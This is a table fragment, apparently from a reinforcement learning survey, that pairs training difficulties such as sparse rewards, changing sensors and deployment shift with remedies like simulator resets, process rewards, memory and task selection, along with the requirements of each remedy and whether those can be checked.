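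| Errors build up from step to step, or late steps are hard to reach | Simulator resets, with linear Q★ and a clear best action | A simulator that can return to earlier states | Resets yes, the conditions on Q★ rarely |
| Only a complete, correct response earns a reward | Process rewards | A reliable judge of each step | Partly, on steps with known answers |
| Tasks look the same but need different actions | Memory | A policy that uses its history, and tasks where a wrong try is affordable | Yes, on unused tasks from the same distribution |
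| Similar tasks hide the policy they share | Strong Proximity, with shared deterministic transitions | Tasks with one policy that is good from every state, and a value oracle | Only in sampled tasks and states |
| Good features are unknown | Transfer from source tasks | Simulators of source tasks that cover the target's transitions | Access yes, coverage only with target data |
| The sensors change | An undo map | A solved source task and an informative action sequence | Largely, by comparing feature statistics and testing the policy |
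| A physical parameter changes | The context-enhanced Bellman equation | Derivatives and an observable context | Yes, if the equations are reliable |
| Many training tasks are redundant | Task selection | A large pool of similar tasks | Partly, at the initial policy |
| Deployment differs from training | More relevant training tasks | Knowledge of the tasks in deployment | Only if the designer can sample them |
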